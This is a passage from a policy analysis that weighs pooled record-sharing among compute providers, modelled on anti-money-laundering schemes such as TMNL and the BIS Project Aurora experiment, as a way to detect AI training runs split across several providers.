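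| Model for compute | What starts the exchange | One developer, own name at all five | Five subsidiaries, one at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b) | One provider's suspicion | Found if a provider asks the others | Missed unless a provider knows another subsidiary's name |
| Section 314(a) | The authority's suspicion | Found once the authority circulates the name | Found only if the authority lists each subsidiary |
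| COSMIC | Agreed warning signs | Missed unless using several providers is a sign | Possible if unclear ownership is a sign |
| Full pool | Nothing; everyone is included | Found | Found if the pool includes true ownership |

### The Dutch banks' joint monitoring company

Five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank) tried the last of these approaches. In July 2020 they set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for patterns that no single bank could see. Together they handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. For a pilot, they combined a year of transactions.

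The company depended on a change in the law that had not yet happened. When the banks signed the agreement, they expected the Netherlands to amend its money-laundering law to permit collective monitoring (Ropes & Gray, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, 2020). The EU then wrote its own regulation, and in February 2024 a Dutch newspaper reported that the scheme didn't comply with it (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). By July the banks had decided to close the scheme. O'Donoghue (2024), in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, attributed the decision to this conflict and said the banks would look for a model that the new rules allowed.

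TMNL's closure is evidence of a legal obstacle rather than of poor detection, since the banks didn't say that pooling had failed to find launderers. The new EU rules may be more flexible than the old Dutch ones. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) says they leave more room for information-sharing partnerships. But five large banks with official support spent about four years on a system they then had to abandon, so compute providers would be unwise to build a shared register before a law clearly permits one.

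### Project Aurora's test with invented data

The best figures on what pooling adds come from *Project Aurora*, an experiment by the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution in Switzerland owned by central banks. Researchers simulated two months of payments among 155,250 imaginary people and companies with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. They included criminals who laundered money either by moving it through many layers of accounts or by breaking it into amounts below reporting thresholds, which is known as smurfing.

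The researchers then tried to find the launderers using three sets of data: each institution's own payments, all payments in one country, and all payments across the six countries. They compared the kind of fixed rules banks commonly use with four machine-learning models. A graph neural network, which learns from both the accounts and the connections between them, worked best.

| Method | Launderers found | False alarms, compared with fixed rules at single institutions |
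|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each institution alone | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Machine learning, each institution alone | More than twice as many | About 40% fewer |
| Machine learning, all countries pooled | About 80% | More than 75% fewer |
| The same, with encrypted and blurred data | About 75% | About 80% fewer |
| Institutions train a joint model but keep their data | Slightly under 70% | About 40% fewer |

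The project's summary says that pooling data with privacy protection finds up to three times as many launderers. That figure compares old software at single institutions with new software on pooled data, so it combines two improvements. The new software raised detection from 25% to more than 50% without any data sharing. Pooling accounts for the rest, which is still a large gain.

The last row suggests that linking customers may be difficult without combining records. When institutions shared only what their models had learned, each got better at spotting its own launderers but often missed the connections to accounts at other institutions. Detecting a split training run depends on finding those connections.

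Invented data can't show how well this would work in practice. The researchers decided how the launderers behaved and gave the better-performing models labelled examples to learn from, so the test measures how well software recovers patterns the researchers already knew. Every institution in the test recorded the same information in the same format with nothing missing, whereas real banks' records have gaps and errors. Real launderers would also change their methods once they knew that banks were pooling data. No one knows how many launderers a real bank fails to catch, so a figure like 80% can't be checked outside a simulation. The Bank says real-world trials are essential.

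### Objections to pooling compute customers' records

Pooling records is more sensitive among compute providers than among banks, because some providers compete with their own customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers and also build models. If they could see how many chips each customer rents, and from when, they could work out how large a rival's next model will be.

Antitrust law is a separate obstacle to sharing records. Competitors that know each other's customers and sales can more easily keep prices high or agree not to poach each other's customers. American regulators used to give some assurance to companies that exchanged figures through an independent third party, if the figures were more than three months old and no company could be identified from them. They withdrew that guidance, originally written for health care, in 2023. It would have been little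 help here anyway, because a 100-day run would be over before its figures could be shared, and providers couldn't use anonymous data to match customers across their records.

Private set intersection, the encrypted comparison of lists that Egan and Heim recommend, answers only part of the objection. A provider would still learn from a match that its customer also buys from a competitor, which is useful when the contract comes up for renewal. The simplest solution is to send the records to a public authority and give providers no results. If providers didn't trust the government with the full list, an independent body could do the matching and pass only the matches to the authority.

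Customers would still worry about confidentiality. *Project Aurora* warns that any central store of data could become a "honeypot" for criminals, insiders and hostile states, and that encrypted records can still count as personal data if someone holds the key. A compute register could reduce the risk by listing only names, owners, dates and chip-hours for customers above a certain size, with no code, data or models. A register of 500 customers with 18 monthly totals each would contain 9,000 figures, which is small enough to encrypt fully. Full encryption proved impossible for the project's payment data.

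Contracts that promise secrecy are the easiest obstacle to remove, because a law can override them, as section 314(b) does for banks. A compute law could also address antitrust concerns by expressly exempting the sharing of a narrow set of facts, as Congress did in 2015 for companies sharing information about cyber threats.

### Where compute is easier, and where it is harder

The regulator's main advantage is that there are few large compute customers. Banks named nearly 11 million businesses in currency transaction reports in 2023, while even a broad list of large compute customers might have 500 names, which makes 124,750 possible pairs. If a computer compared their owners, payers and technical contacts and wrongly linked one pair in a thousand, staff would have about 125 false links, which they could check by hand without a neural network.

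The sums are also much larger, so a provider can justify several days of checks on a contract worth $56–84 million, whereas a bank has little reason to spend an hour on a $9,000 deposit. A frontier run also involves many engineers, any of whom could report a deliberate split. FinCEN's whistleblower programme offers rewards but evaluated only 198 new tips and referrals in 2025, so rewards alone may not bring in much information.

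American compute providers, however, have no equivalent of FinCEN. Banks send their reports to FinCEN, and 464 agencies can search them. An authority for compute would need far fewer staff, but it would need the power to collect names from every provider and ask for explanations. It would also need agreements with other countries, because many compute providers are abroad and Aurora's national pools couldn't be used to trace networks across a border.

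The lack of past cases may be the most lasting difficulty. Aurora's best models learned from payments already labelled as criminal or legitimate, but a compute regulator has no known split runs to label. Records from honest developers could fill part of this gap. Several openly rent from more than one provider, so an authority could remove the names from their records and test whether its matching method reconnects the accounts. The test would measure how often the method misses links that nobody is hiding, which a regulator should know at a minimum before relying on it to find hidden ones.
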